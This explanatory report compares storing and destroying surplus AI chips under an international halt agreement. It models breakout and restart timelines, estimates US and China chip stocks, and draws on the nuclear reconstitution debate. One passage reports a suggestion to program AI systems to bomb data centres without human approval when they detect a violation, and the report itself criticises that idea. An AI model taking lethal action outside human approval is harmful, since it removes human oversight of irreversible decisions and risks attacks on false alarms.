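# Repeated breakout and restart when AI chips are stored or destroyed

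## Stored chips, destroyed chips and how an agreement can fail

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Some researchers want governments to sign a halt agreement, which would ban or cap the development of more capable AI. Its members would have many more AI chips than they could lawfully use, and they would have to either lock the surplus in monitored stores or destroy it. The choice matters mainly if the agreement breaks down, because only stored chips can be used again. Most writing on the subject considers a single breakdown. Few authors have asked what happens if the agreement breaks down, is restored and breaks down again, or if one state's decision to switch its chips back on leads others to do the same.

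### Why agreements focus on chips

AI improves through greater computing power and better algorithms, and computing power is easier to count and lock up. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest draft of a halt agreement. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The plan centers on chips because developers need thousands of them to train a leading model and because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that TSMC depends on.

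Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can readily find a data centre with 100,000 chips from its size and power draw, and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

These counts are in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. A chip-month is the computing done by one H100-equivalent running for a month. Training runs are usually measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations they take.

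### An agreement that fails twice

In a hypothetical case, states A, B and C sign a halt agreement and seal most of their AI chips in warehouses monitored by one another's inspectors. The sealed chips, which are intact, switched off and monitored, are called stored stock. Three years later, A's government convinces itself that B is cheating, sends the inspectors home and starts training a more capable model. A's decision to resume banned development at scale is a breakout, and bringing its chips back into banned use is a restart. B restarts its own chips after a response lag of six weeks, the time it needs to confirm what A is doing and decide how to respond. C has no dispute with either state, but it restarts too because it does not want to be the only one still halted. A chain like this, in which each state's restart gives others a reason to follow, is a cascade.

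A serious accident with one of the new models frightens all three governments. They stop training and put the agreement back into force, which is a renewal. The chips return to the warehouses, but all three states now have better models and engineers who have already restarted a sealed stock once. B has also hidden some chips, leaving them out of the declared count, so they are neither stored nor destroyed. Two years later B breaks out, and this time C restarts within days.

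If the three states had destroyed their surplus chips at the start, A would have begun its breakout with far fewer: those it was still allowed to run, any it had hidden, and any its factories could make. A might then have needed longer to build a dangerous model, or might not have tried. It might equally have put its effort into chip factories.

### What can be done with surplus chips

A halt agreement can treat surplus chips in three ways. The first is monitored permitted use, in which the chips keep running existing AI services while inspectors check that nobody is training anything forbidden. Owners keep most of the economic value, but the inspectors' job is demanding because they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted work. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so slow cables would limit a cluster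 to permitted work.

Sealed storage gives up that economic value in exchange for a simpler check. Inspectors only have to confirm that the chips are present and switched off, but they must keep doing so for as long as the agreement lasts. They need to check each destroyed chip only once, since neither a change of government nor a broken seal can bring it back into use.

Destroying chips leaves in place the factories that made them, the designs, the engineers' skills, the trained models and the algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, after one year of unrestrained algorithmic progress, a state that had destroyed two thirds of its chips could do as much with the remaining third as it once did with all of them. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.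 Any plan that relied on destroying chips would have to restrict research too, or its effect would fade.

States can also combine storage and destruction. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for delaying superintelligence, includes a reserve of chips that each side may use if the deal fails.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be done safely, which they expect will take perhaps decades. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and both sit on its Executive Council. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train V3. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

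The rules require any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025, to be moved to a declared facility within 120 days and stay open to inspection there. Smaller sets may remain outside if nobody links them together or uses them for banned training. The threshold is based on the training limits. Sixteen H100s running efficiently need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so a small undeclared cluster would take a long time to reach the prohibited scale.

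Two years on 16 chips is 384 chip-months. Once running, a store of 100,000 H100-equivalents, working together at the same efficiency, would get through that in under three hours, so the limit in the treaty would delay it only that long. Getting sealed chips installed, powered and connected would take far longer, and a state racing for superintelligence would want a run many times larger.

Most declared chips would stay in use under the draft. Sealed storage is a fallback for chips that inspectors cannot be confident are doing only permitted work. The owner must switch these chips off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually verify that they stay off. This provision could come to cover a great many chips, because Scher and colleagues expect monitoring to become harder, and possibly impossible, the further AI advances before an agreement begins.

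Destruction has a smaller place. Owners may not destroy chips without oversight, and a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the coalition's technical body has certified its destruction. The rule closes an obvious loophole, since a state could otherwise report chips as scrapped and move them to a secret site. Destruction also appears as a response to violation. If a state persists in dangerous development after diplomacy and sanctions have failed, other members may sabotage, seize or bomb its AI hardware. Gathering chips into known facilities makes this easier, and Scher and colleagues count that in the plan's favour: a state that expects to lose its chips has less reason to break out. (They use "breakout" narrowly, for an attempt to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it.)

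A state may leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, but in that time it has to hand over its large clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. This is meant to stop a departing state from racing ahead and others from following it. It is doubtful that the clause would work, because a government would have to give up the most just when it has decided the agreement no longer serves its interests. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are difficult in practice. Enforcement against the two leading members, the United States and China, is weaker still. The Executive Council acts by consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself, and the other would have to act alone.

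Scher and colleagues consider the objection that their plan, which keeps existing AI chips in use, leaves breakout times too short. They write that if states decommissioned those chips and the supply chain behind them, a country might need a decade or more to build what it would need for superintelligence, giving others plenty of time to intervene. They keep the chips because they believe inspectors can track them and verify their use, and because existing AI services are valuable. In their judgement, a longer breakout time is not clearly worth shutting off all AI chips.

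That judgement assumes that verification and enforcement both work. The decade of delay applies when the factories are destroyed as well as the chips. If a state destroys its chips but keeps its factories, the delay depends on how fast those factories can replace the chips. The draft addresses this case separately by letting the Executive Council cap yearly chip production. The articles on withdrawal, enforcement and revision contain no procedure for putting the agreement back into force after it collapses.

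### Destroying a fraction on each side

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a much simpler deal in which the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He says this would be fairly easy to verify, in response to the common objection that verifying a deal to slow AI would be impossible. An inspector can see that a chip has been crushed, but it is much harder to show that a working chip is not advancing AI capabilities.

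Greenblatt concedes that a comprehensive deal, if governments carried it out well, would probably be better than destroying chips, because it would leave them available for safety research and ordinary economic work. The START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow cut their nuclear arsenals, are only a partial comparison, because a surplus warhead has almost no economic use, while even an old AI chip can do something useful. The plan also requires each side to know roughly how many chips the other has, and an undercount does more damage when a larger share is destroyed.

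Suppose one side has ten million H100-equivalents and the other has two million. If both destroy half, they have five million and one million left. The stronger side still has five times as many, so it may be willing to agree, and any given amount of training now takes up twice as large a share of the remaining capacity. But the surviving chips can still be used for training. Unless the two sides also limit that use, the deal slows AI development without halting it. The deal also doesn't restrict the production of new chips.

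The MIRI draft therefore depends on inspectors staying for decades and on members acting when the inspectors raise an alarm, while Greenblatt's plan depends on an accurate count of chips at the start and on somebody watching the factories afterwards.

### Where talks stand in late 2026

No government has agreed to store or destroy its AI chips. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping decided to restart official AI talks, which the United States and China had not held since 2024, according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments, which are discussed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and a channel for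 reporting AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency, Xinhua. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for coordination on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). They did agree that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That same week, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

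Those chip restrictions matter for any later bargain. Bessent described China's own chip industry as "probably many years behind". If that is right, equal cuts would soon leave the two sides unequal, because the side with better access to factories could replace its destroyed chips sooner. China would have a reason to prefer storage, and the United States might find destruction easier to accept.

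### Two open questions

Destroying chips reduces how many a state can switch back on the first time an agreement collapses. By the second or third collapse, whether it still dampens restarts depends more on how many chips factories have made in the meantime, how many each state had hidden, and how much algorithms have improved.

If all sides keep stored chips, this could make an agreement more stable or speed its collapse. A government that knows its rivals can restart within weeks may see little to gain from breaking out. But it may also fear that a rival will restart first, and so decide to restart before the rival does.

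## How long one state's restart leaves the others to respond

A state that breaks out of a halt agreement must still do a lot of computing before it has a dangerous model. How long this takes depends on whether it stored or destroyed its surplus chips.

The time to respond runs from the first state's restart until it has done enough computing to train a dangerous model. Until then, a second state can still prevent the danger. The gap runs from that point until the second state has done the same amount of computing, and in that period it faces a rival that has a dangerous model while it has none. A measure that lengthens one of these periods may not affect the other.

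### Two equal states

The numbers in this illustration are invented. States A and B each give up 10 million H100-equivalents under a halt agreement. State A later breaks out, and State B restarts one month later. Either state needs 30 million chip-months of computing to train a dangerous model. At the efficiency assumed in the MIRI draft, that is about 8 × 10^28 FLOP, or nearly 80,000 times the largest training run the draft would permit.

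Suppose first that both states stored their chips. A has to install, power and connect its chips, and then they all run at once. If A has S chips and needs d months to start them, it has done S(t − d) chip-months of computing by month t, counting from its restart. It reaches a danger level of N chip-months in month d + N/S. If d is one month and N/S is three months, A arrives in month 4 and B in month 5. This formula leaves out any new chips either state makes during the race.

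If they destroyed the chips instead, A has to restart its factories and build up a new stock. Its factories take f months to deliver the first usable chips and then add p chips a month, so by month t it has p(t − f) chips running. Because the number of chips rises steadily from zero, the average over those t − f months is half the final number, and the total computing done is p(t − f)²/2. A reaches the danger level in month f + √(2N/p). With a factory delay of six months and production of 0.5 million chips a month, the square root is about 11 months, so A reaches the danger level around month 17 and B around month 18.

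Destroying the chips gives B 13 more months to respond, but the gap between A and B is still one month because everything that slowed A also slowed B. That gap equals the response lag.

However, B could use the longer race after destruction to catch up. To draw level with A in the storage case, B would already need to have 15 million stored chips, 50% more than A. After destruction, B would need to make about 0.6 million chips a month, only 20% more than A, and it might manage that by putting more money and engineers into its factories while A is still building up.

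### When one state is weaker

Suppose B's chip industry is much smaller than A's and can make only 0.1 million chips a month. If the states destroyed their chips, B arrives at about month 31.5, more than 14 months behind A. If they stored their chips instead, and A had 10 million to store and B had 1 million, A arrives in month 4 and B in month 32.

| Illustration | A arrives | B arrives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
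| Stored, 10 million chips each | Month 4 | Month 5 | 1 month |
| Destroyed, equal factories | Month 17 | Month 18 | 1 month |
| Stored, B has 1 million chips | Month 4 | Month 32 | 28 months |
| Destroyed, B makes 0.1 million a month | Month 17 | Month 31.5 | 14.5 months |

States restart on equal terms only if they have equal stocks of stored chips or, where chips were destroyed, equal capacity to make new ones. A state with a tenth of the stored chips needs ten times as long to do the same computing, but a state with a tenth of the production needs only about three times as long. The second delay is shorter because a state has more chips running the longer it keeps building, so the time it needs depends on the square root of its production.

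The 32-month figure is too high because it leaves out B's factories. If B also made 0.1 million chips a month from the sixth month after its own restart, it would reach the danger level at about month 21.5. The omission doesn't affect A, which would reach it with stored chips before its factories had delivered anything.

### Chip stocks and factories in 2026

The fullest public estimates of chip stocks and production come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of these were probably running. The total had tripled within the year.

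The five largest suppliers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, according to figures in Voronoi's sales chart *Ranked*. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that rate continued through 2026, the world stock of AI chips would reach a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

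Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 percent of this computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on Epoch AI's data, put it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models. An agreement that required each side to destroy the same number of chips would therefore take more computing power from the United States than from China.

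Chip production is more unequal than chip stocks. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, while Nvidia will make about 6 million. Huawei's best chip of the year has about half the computing power of an H100. Huawei's total output is about 60,000 H100-equivalents a month, roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's 1.6 million. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030, largely because American export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China.

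These estimates are rough. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's rated peak arithmetic speed, which can differ from its real performance. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its figures an uncertainty of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction.

### The race between the United States and China

Based on the 2025 stock and the two national shares, the United States would have about 14 million H100-equivalents to store and China about 2 million. Nvidia's output can represent US production after destruction, and Huawei's can represent China's. The other assumptions are unchanged: 30 million chip-months, a response lag of one month, and delays of one month for stored chips and six months for factories.

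| Surplus chips | First to restart | United States arrives | China arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | United States | Month 3 | Month 17 |
| Stored | China | Month 4 | Month 16 |
| Destroyed | United States | Month 12 | Month 39 |
| Destroyed | China | Month 13 | Month 38 |

The United States arrives first in every case, even when China restarts first. An American breakout from storage leaves China three months to respond and then puts it 14 months behind. If both sides had destroyed their chips, China would have a year to respond but would then be more than two years behind.

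Destruction produces the wider gap here, whereas storage did in the invented example. In that example, B had a tenth of A's stored chips and a fifth of its production. China has about a seventh of the American stock but only a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's production, so it falls further behind if the chips are destroyed and both sides must rely on new production. China therefore has to choose between more warning and a smaller gap.

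The American factory figure depends on Taiwan, because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips there. If a war or blockade cut the American supply to a tenth of Nvidia's current supply, the United States would reach the danger level around month 25 instead of month 12, and its lead over China would fall by about half. Taiwan's government would also influence whether an American breakout succeeded. Counting other suppliers changes the timing much less. Google's chips alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, but including them means the United States would reach the danger level only about a month sooner.

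The gap in computing power is also a poor guide to the gap in capability. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, although China had far fewer chips. Good algorithms and concentrated effort can make up for a large shortage of chips.

### Which assumptions matter most

The danger level affects the gap most and has the least evidence behind it. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. If the danger level were 3 million chip-months instead of 30 million, an American breakout from storage would put China about two months behind instead of 14. After destruction, the gap would fall from 26 months to nine. The gap shrinks by a larger proportion in the storage case because computing time there rises in direct proportion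 to the danger level, while after destruction it rises with the square root. Better algorithms would also lower the danger level over time.

China's arrival from storage is almost as uncertain, because it depends on which chips China could use. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. With a stock of 1 million instead of 2 million, China would arrive in month 32 after an American restart rather than month 17. A government planning a breakout would care most about the chips on its own territory, because it could seize those regardless of who owned them, while it might lose access to any that its companies rented abroad.

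For the United States, the start-up delay matters more than the exact size of the stock. Fourteen million chips need only about two months to do the computing, so a three-month delay would make up more than half of the total time. According to Epoch AI, the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year, but it was working in data centres that already had power and cables. Chips stacked in a distant warehouse would take longer to bring back, especially if their owners were using the old data centres for something else. Negotiators could therefore gain some warning time without destroying any chips by requiring members to take stored chips out of their servers and keep them far from large power supplies.

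The length of a breakout also depends on how much of its chip stock a state can use for one project. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's running computing power. Many other companies used the rest for other work, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. If an American breakout used only as many chips as OpenAI had then, it would take about 19 months instead of three. A government could requisition more, but it would have to connect chips of different designs spread over many sites.

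Hidden chips could undo much of the effect of destruction. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. Inspectors might find many of these. But if China hid 660,000 chips, destroyed the rest and then broke out, it would reach the danger level in month 27 instead of month 38. With 1.6 million hidden chips, it would reach that level in month 17, about a month later than if it had stored its whole stock. The same number of hidden chips would speed up a restart from storage far less, because China would already have 2 million other chips to run.

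If both states face the same factory delay, each extra month postpones both arrivals by a month and leaves the gap between them unchanged. The delay would be short if the agreement had let the factories keep making chips for permitted work, and much longer if members had dismantled the production lines.

### When stored stocks keep growing

The calculations above use the stock at the end of 2025. If national shares stay the same as the stock grows to the level expected by the end of 2026, the United States would have about 38 million H100-equivalents and China about 5 million. An American restart from storage would then reach the danger level in under two months, and China would reach it about six months later. Larger stocks on both sides shorten both the time to respond and the gap between the two countries.

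An agreement that seals existing chips but lets factories add to the stores would keep shortening the warning other states get. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a similar criticism of *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would pause software progress from about 2030 while the number of chips kept rising. The concern is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems quickly build more capable successors. Forethought estimates that total computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. *Plan A* estimates that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster if the deal broke down in 2033 than it would have been at the start, and about 600 times faster if it broke down in 2040. A process that would once have taken a year could then take a couple of weeks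 in 2033, or a day in 2040.

Extra chips have a smaller effect in that estimate than in the formula for stored stock, where ten times as many chips cut the computing time to a tenth. Even so, after two increases of a hundredfold each, the whole race would be shorter than a one-month response lag.

### Using the extra months

If B only restarts its own chips, it is one month behind in month 17, just as it would have been in month 4. The extra year helps only if B or other states use it to stop A or slow it down.

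The other states could begin by negotiating. A's government may have broken out because it wrongly believed that B was cheating. Seventeen months leaves time for inspectors to investigate and for A to change its mind, but four months may be too short even to agree on who should inspect what. Sanctions, which Scher and colleagues would try before sabotage, tend to take time to hurt, so they suit a slow restart better than a fast one.

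Restricting a state's chip supply delays it most when done early. In the illustration with two equal states, A's factories start delivering chips in month 6, and A would reach the danger level around month 17. If other states stopped all production in month 8, by cutting off essential supplies or by sabotage, A would have only 1 million chips and would not reach that level until month 37. If they waited until month 12, A would have 3 million chips and would reach it in month 19, so waiting four months would shorten the delay by 18 months. After that, the other states would have to attack or disable A's chips to gain much more time.

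The same measures do little against a restart from storage. An embargo on new chips would not affect the 10 million that A already has. B would have to disable A's data centres or cut their power within about three months of deciding to respond. If B disabled half of A's chips before they started running, it would gain three months.

Governments might not act at all. Plan A would place each side's data centres where the other could destroy them after a violation, but Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and race. Destroying the American centres would bring certain and immediate losses. The attacker would have to destroy chip factories too, or the other side could soon replace its chips. A later president might also not share the fear of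 superintelligence that led an earlier one to sign.

An exchange of sabotage would be so damaging partly because Plan A would let both sides build up data centres and automated industry. States that had destroyed their surplus chips would have less to lose, and they could target a few factories before those had produced much. But a slow restart makes it easier to put off a decision. In month 8, A has no dangerous model, its factories have barely begun to deliver, and its government may still be promising to return to the agreement. B's leaders would have to risk a military conflict while the threat still looked small.

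Forethought suggests that, as stocks grow, states might deal with hesitation by programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This could make sense only if a few days' delay would be fatal. A false alarm would also trigger an attack before anyone could check it. If chips were destroyed rather than stored, restarting would take longer, which would leave time to investigate first.

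## Whether stored stocks on every side deter a breakout

If every side keeps stored chips, a government that breaks out may soon be back in the race that the agreement ended, with little or no lead. Nuclear strategists have argued for decades over a similar idea, that a state could deter others from rebuilding a dismantled weapons capability by keeping the parts, materials and skills to rebuild its own. They call this rebuilding reconstitution.

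### Five premises

The argument for chips needs all five of these statements to be true:

1. Other states detect a breakout quickly.
2. They can restart their own chips almost as fast as the state that broke out.
3. That state gains nothing decisive before they do.
4. Their stored chips survive any attack on them.
5. False alarms do not set off restarts.

A state that breaks out under these conditions gains nothing, because its rivals are soon running their chips too. The statement about false alarms is needed because a state ready to restart within days could also restart by mistake.

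Some of the conditions are hard to meet together. Inspections that detect a breakout quickly also show an attacker where the stores are. A state that prepares to restart quickly gives its rivals less time to check whether an alarm is false.

### Deterrence without weapons

The idea dates back to at least 1946, when a committee advising the US secretary of state produced *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The report proposed an international authority that would own the world's bomb materials and the plants that made them. The authority could not defend a plant against the host country's army, so the committee proposed spreading plants and stocks among several nations. If one government seized those on its territory, the others could seize theirs and would be at no disadvantage.

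Besides this balance, the committee wanted stocks of bomb material kept as small as possible and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs. A government that seized the plants would then need a year or more to make enough weapons to influence a war, and the seizure would be an unmistakable warning. In terms of chips, the plan combined the balance that storing them can offer with the long delay that comes from destroying them.

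In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, finds the idea next in the work of the strategist Herman Kahn. Kahn thought that a country able to expand its arms production quickly could sign treaties more safely, since a country that cheated would face an arms race it might lose.

The journalist Jonathan Schell made the fullest case for this kind of deterrence in *The Abolition* (1984). Because nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, Schell proposed using it as a deterrent. Nations would dismantle their weapons but keep regulated preparations for making new ones, and if one state rearmed, the states it threatened would rearm too. Schell wrote that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." He insisted that each state's capacity to rearm should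 be able to survive a first strike. He would also have allowed defences against the small, untested force that a cheat might assemble in secret.

One reader, in a letter to The New York Review of Books, understood Schell to mean that a country should be able to rearm in about a month. Lord Zuckerman, a British scientist who had reviewed Schell's book for the magazine, replied that this was impossible for a country that had got rid of all its weapons. His objection applies less to stored chips, because their owner has not dismantled them.

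Schell later applied his argument to the great powers, writing in *The Power of Abolition* that if Russia violated a ban on nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor anyone else could stop it except by rearming. A halt agreement would face the same difficulty with the United States and China, which other members could hardly coerce.

In the 1990s, several authors proposed "virtual arsenals". Michael Mazarr wanted nuclear states to keep warheads, missiles and guidance systems in separate pieces, so that they could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A RAND study described a version in which the major powers might rebuild hundreds of weapons within months. From 1994, the United States moved partly in this direction by cutting its deployed warheads while keeping others in reserve. Later administrations planned to rely more on factories and less on spare warheads. This suggests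 that a reserve makes cuts easier to accept, but it provides little evidence about whether a reserve can deter on its own, because the United States still had thousands of nuclear weapons.

### Schelling's nervous world

Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of nuclear deterrence, asked in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) what would happen in a disarmed world if a major war broke out or seemed about to, a problem he had first raised in 1962. He argued that every government would have to assume the others were about to rearm, so it would rush to rearm as well. The first to obtain a few weapons might bomb its enemies' rearmament facilities, or demand, under threat of nuclear attack, that they let its inspectors find and dismantle those facilities. It could call this self-defence.

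A dozen or more countries might therefore keep plans to rebuild their weapons quickly and lists of targets in one another's territory. Schelling wrote that "the urge to preempt would dominate" and that "it would be a nervous world." He said rivals might instead agree to rearm together, each building a small arsenal under the inspections already in place, but he did not count on it.

Critics of reconstitution often compare this to the summer of 1914. Germany's war plan required early victories before Russia finished mobilizing its much larger army. Once one power began to mobilize, the others could not safely wait.

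Kahn also saw dangers in the rearmament he thought could discourage cheating. As Ford recounts, Kahn feared that if a disarmament agreement failed, a state that had a lead might attack its rival to prevent a new balance of terror. He expected governments to hide weapons because they suspected others of doing so. A few hidden bombs would matter little between states with thousands of weapons each, but they could be decisive if everyone else had none. Kahn therefore thought moderately large arsenals might be safer than very small ones.

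Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who generally trusted nuclear deterrence, thought that only finished weapons deter. He argued that states relying on their factories would worry constantly that rivals would rearm faster. He also argued that an aggressor could seize a city while its rivals were still rearming, then keep it because they would be unwilling to start a nuclear war to get it back.

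Ford adds an objection he thinks other authors have neglected. The threat to rearm works best against a state that wants nuclear weapons only because others might have them. A state that fears a neighbour's stronger army may want them anyway, and may prefer a world where everyone has rearmed to one where it is permanently weaker. A state falling behind economically or militarily under a halt agreement might reason the same way about AI.

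Open defiance may also be less common than ambiguous breaches. In *Enforcement*, part of a longer study of nuclear abolition, Perkovich and Acton expect governments to argue over whether a violation was deliberate, how serious it was and how soon they had to act. They worry that a state in a crisis might begin to rebuild its arsenal simply to show resolve, and that its adversary would race to match it. They cite the defence expert Michael Quinlan, who concluded that a world in which a few states kept modest arsenals would be more stable than one with only virtual arsenals.

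### Replies to Schelling

Alex Bollfrass (2009) argued in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, a post on the blog of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, that Schelling overrated what a handful of bombs could do, because nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities but wars end when armies are defeated. In the American Civil War, the South fought on after losing Atlanta and Richmond and gave up only when its armies were surrounded.

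Bollfrass also thought Schelling had assumed that present political relations would carry over into a world without nuclear weapons, though such a world could not come about unless those relations improved. Governments that had agreed to give up nuclear weapons would already have settled many disputes and built a way to punish violators with conventional forces. They would have plans to rearm but would weigh the drawbacks before doing so.

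These replies are weaker for chips. States would sign a halt agreement because they feared that superintelligence could be decisive, so the possibility that it might not be would not reassure them. If an accident frightened them into signing, they might also still be bitter rivals. The point about weighing downsides still applies, since a government that restarts its chips takes on the dangers that led it to sign.

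Other defenders have tried to show that a rearmament race would be fairly stable. Mazarr thought it highly unlikely that states would plan to launch weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford sees little basis for this confidence, because the side that was ahead would have a strong reason to strike, whatever its doctrine. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, suggested that the first weapons returned to alert would make the rest of the race more stable. Ford replies that this makes ready weapons sound safer than dismantled ones, which is the opposite of what Blair set out to show.

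James Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, treats stability as dependent on circumstances and looks for the conditions under which states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that an adversary might. He observes that virtual deterrence rests on the same self-help reasoning that people normally use against disarmament. In a book on deep nuclear reductions, Acton used the early Cold War, when both superpowers had few weapons, to argue that most of the problems associated with small arsenals are not really caused by their size. A 2018 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists concluded instead that finding and destroying the remaining weapons becomes more valuable as stockpiles shrink, and that a first strike may become tempting in a severe crisis.

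The disagreement can't be settled from history, because no group of rivals has ever given up its nuclear weapons and relied on the ability to rebuild them. No group is likely to do so soon. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Russia, North Korea, Pakistan and Israel all feel too threatened to consider disarming.

### Detecting a restart and answering it

A large restart of AI chips should be easier to detect than a small nuclear programme. Schelling pointed out that enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his refrigerator's freezer compartment. Thousands of running chips are much harder to hide. To recover sealed chips, a state also has to break the seals and send the inspectors away, which is the sort of plain signal the 1946 committee wanted. Chips that the agreement leaves in permitted use may give no such signal, because their owner can start banned training without moving them.

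Governments may still be slow to act on what they see. David Kay, a weapons inspector whom Ford cites, observed that leaders tend to overlook violations when admitting them would force painful choices. Between the world wars, for example, Allied inspectors ignored evidence that Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles. Leaders who had signed a halt agreement would have a similar motive to overlook a breach, because restarting in response would resume a race they had wanted to end. They could take several months to respond even if inspectors reported the breach on the first day.

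States would compete over how quickly they could restart. Ford expects states with virtual arsenals to design weapons for rapid assembly, and he doubts that any treaty could equalize their speed, since warhead designs are secret and weapons industries differ so much. Restart speed would be easier to manage with chips, because most are commercial products and inspectors could count the empty data centres and spare power connections that a fast restart would need. Permitted AI work would also keep engineers on every side in practice. Skilled nuclear workers are harder to replace. Perkovich and Acton note that machinists learn to make weapon parts on the job, and that the skill could die out with them.

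Even if every state restarts quickly, unequal stocks weaken the deterrent. With the national stocks of late 2025, China would reach the danger level 14 months after an American breakout, even though it restarted only one month after the breakout. China's stored chips would do little to deter the United States, while American chips would strongly deter China. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed placing plants in other countries to address a similar imbalance in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs. To get the same effect with chips, the United States would have to destroy most of its surplus or store it abroad.

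Kahn's point about hidden weapons is a reason to keep stocks large. Suppose the two equal states in the earlier illustration each have 10 million surplus chips, and State A has hidden another million. If both stored their surplus, the hidden chips would increase A's lead from one month to about 1.3 months. If both destroyed their surplus, A could run its hidden chips while its factories were starting up, and its lead would grow to nearly four months. Storing the surplus therefore reduces both what a state gains by hiding a few chips and what it has to fear if it suspects a rival of hiding some.

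### Attacks on stored chips

Stored chips can deter only if they survive, and this is the weakest part of the argument. Schelling recalled that American strategists took about two decades to make their nuclear forces safe from surprise attack, partly by spreading missiles out so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Storing warheads apart from their missiles reverses much of that work. An attacker can destroy the missile, the warhead or the means of bringing them together, and needs few strikes if the warheads are stored in clusters. Inspections also make it impossible to keep the stores secret.

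Schell's proposal had this problem too. He suggested that states could disperse their weapons facilities once rearmament began, but he also wanted intrusive inspections beforehand. Perkovich and Acton point out that the inspections would reveal the facilities' locations, so an enemy could destroy them before they were dispersed. Mazarr, who supported virtual arsenals, conceded that verification and survival "trade off fairly directly."

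A chip store has the same weaknesses. The owner of sealed chips has to move them to a data centre with power, cooling and fast connections before using them. An attacker could bomb the warehouse, block the roads or destroy the electrical substation. Storing chips far from power supplies gives more warning of a breakout, but it also creates more places where an attacker could interrupt the response. If A destroyed nine tenths of B's 10 million chips while restarting its own, B would arrive 28 months after A instead of one month after, assuming B made no new chips.

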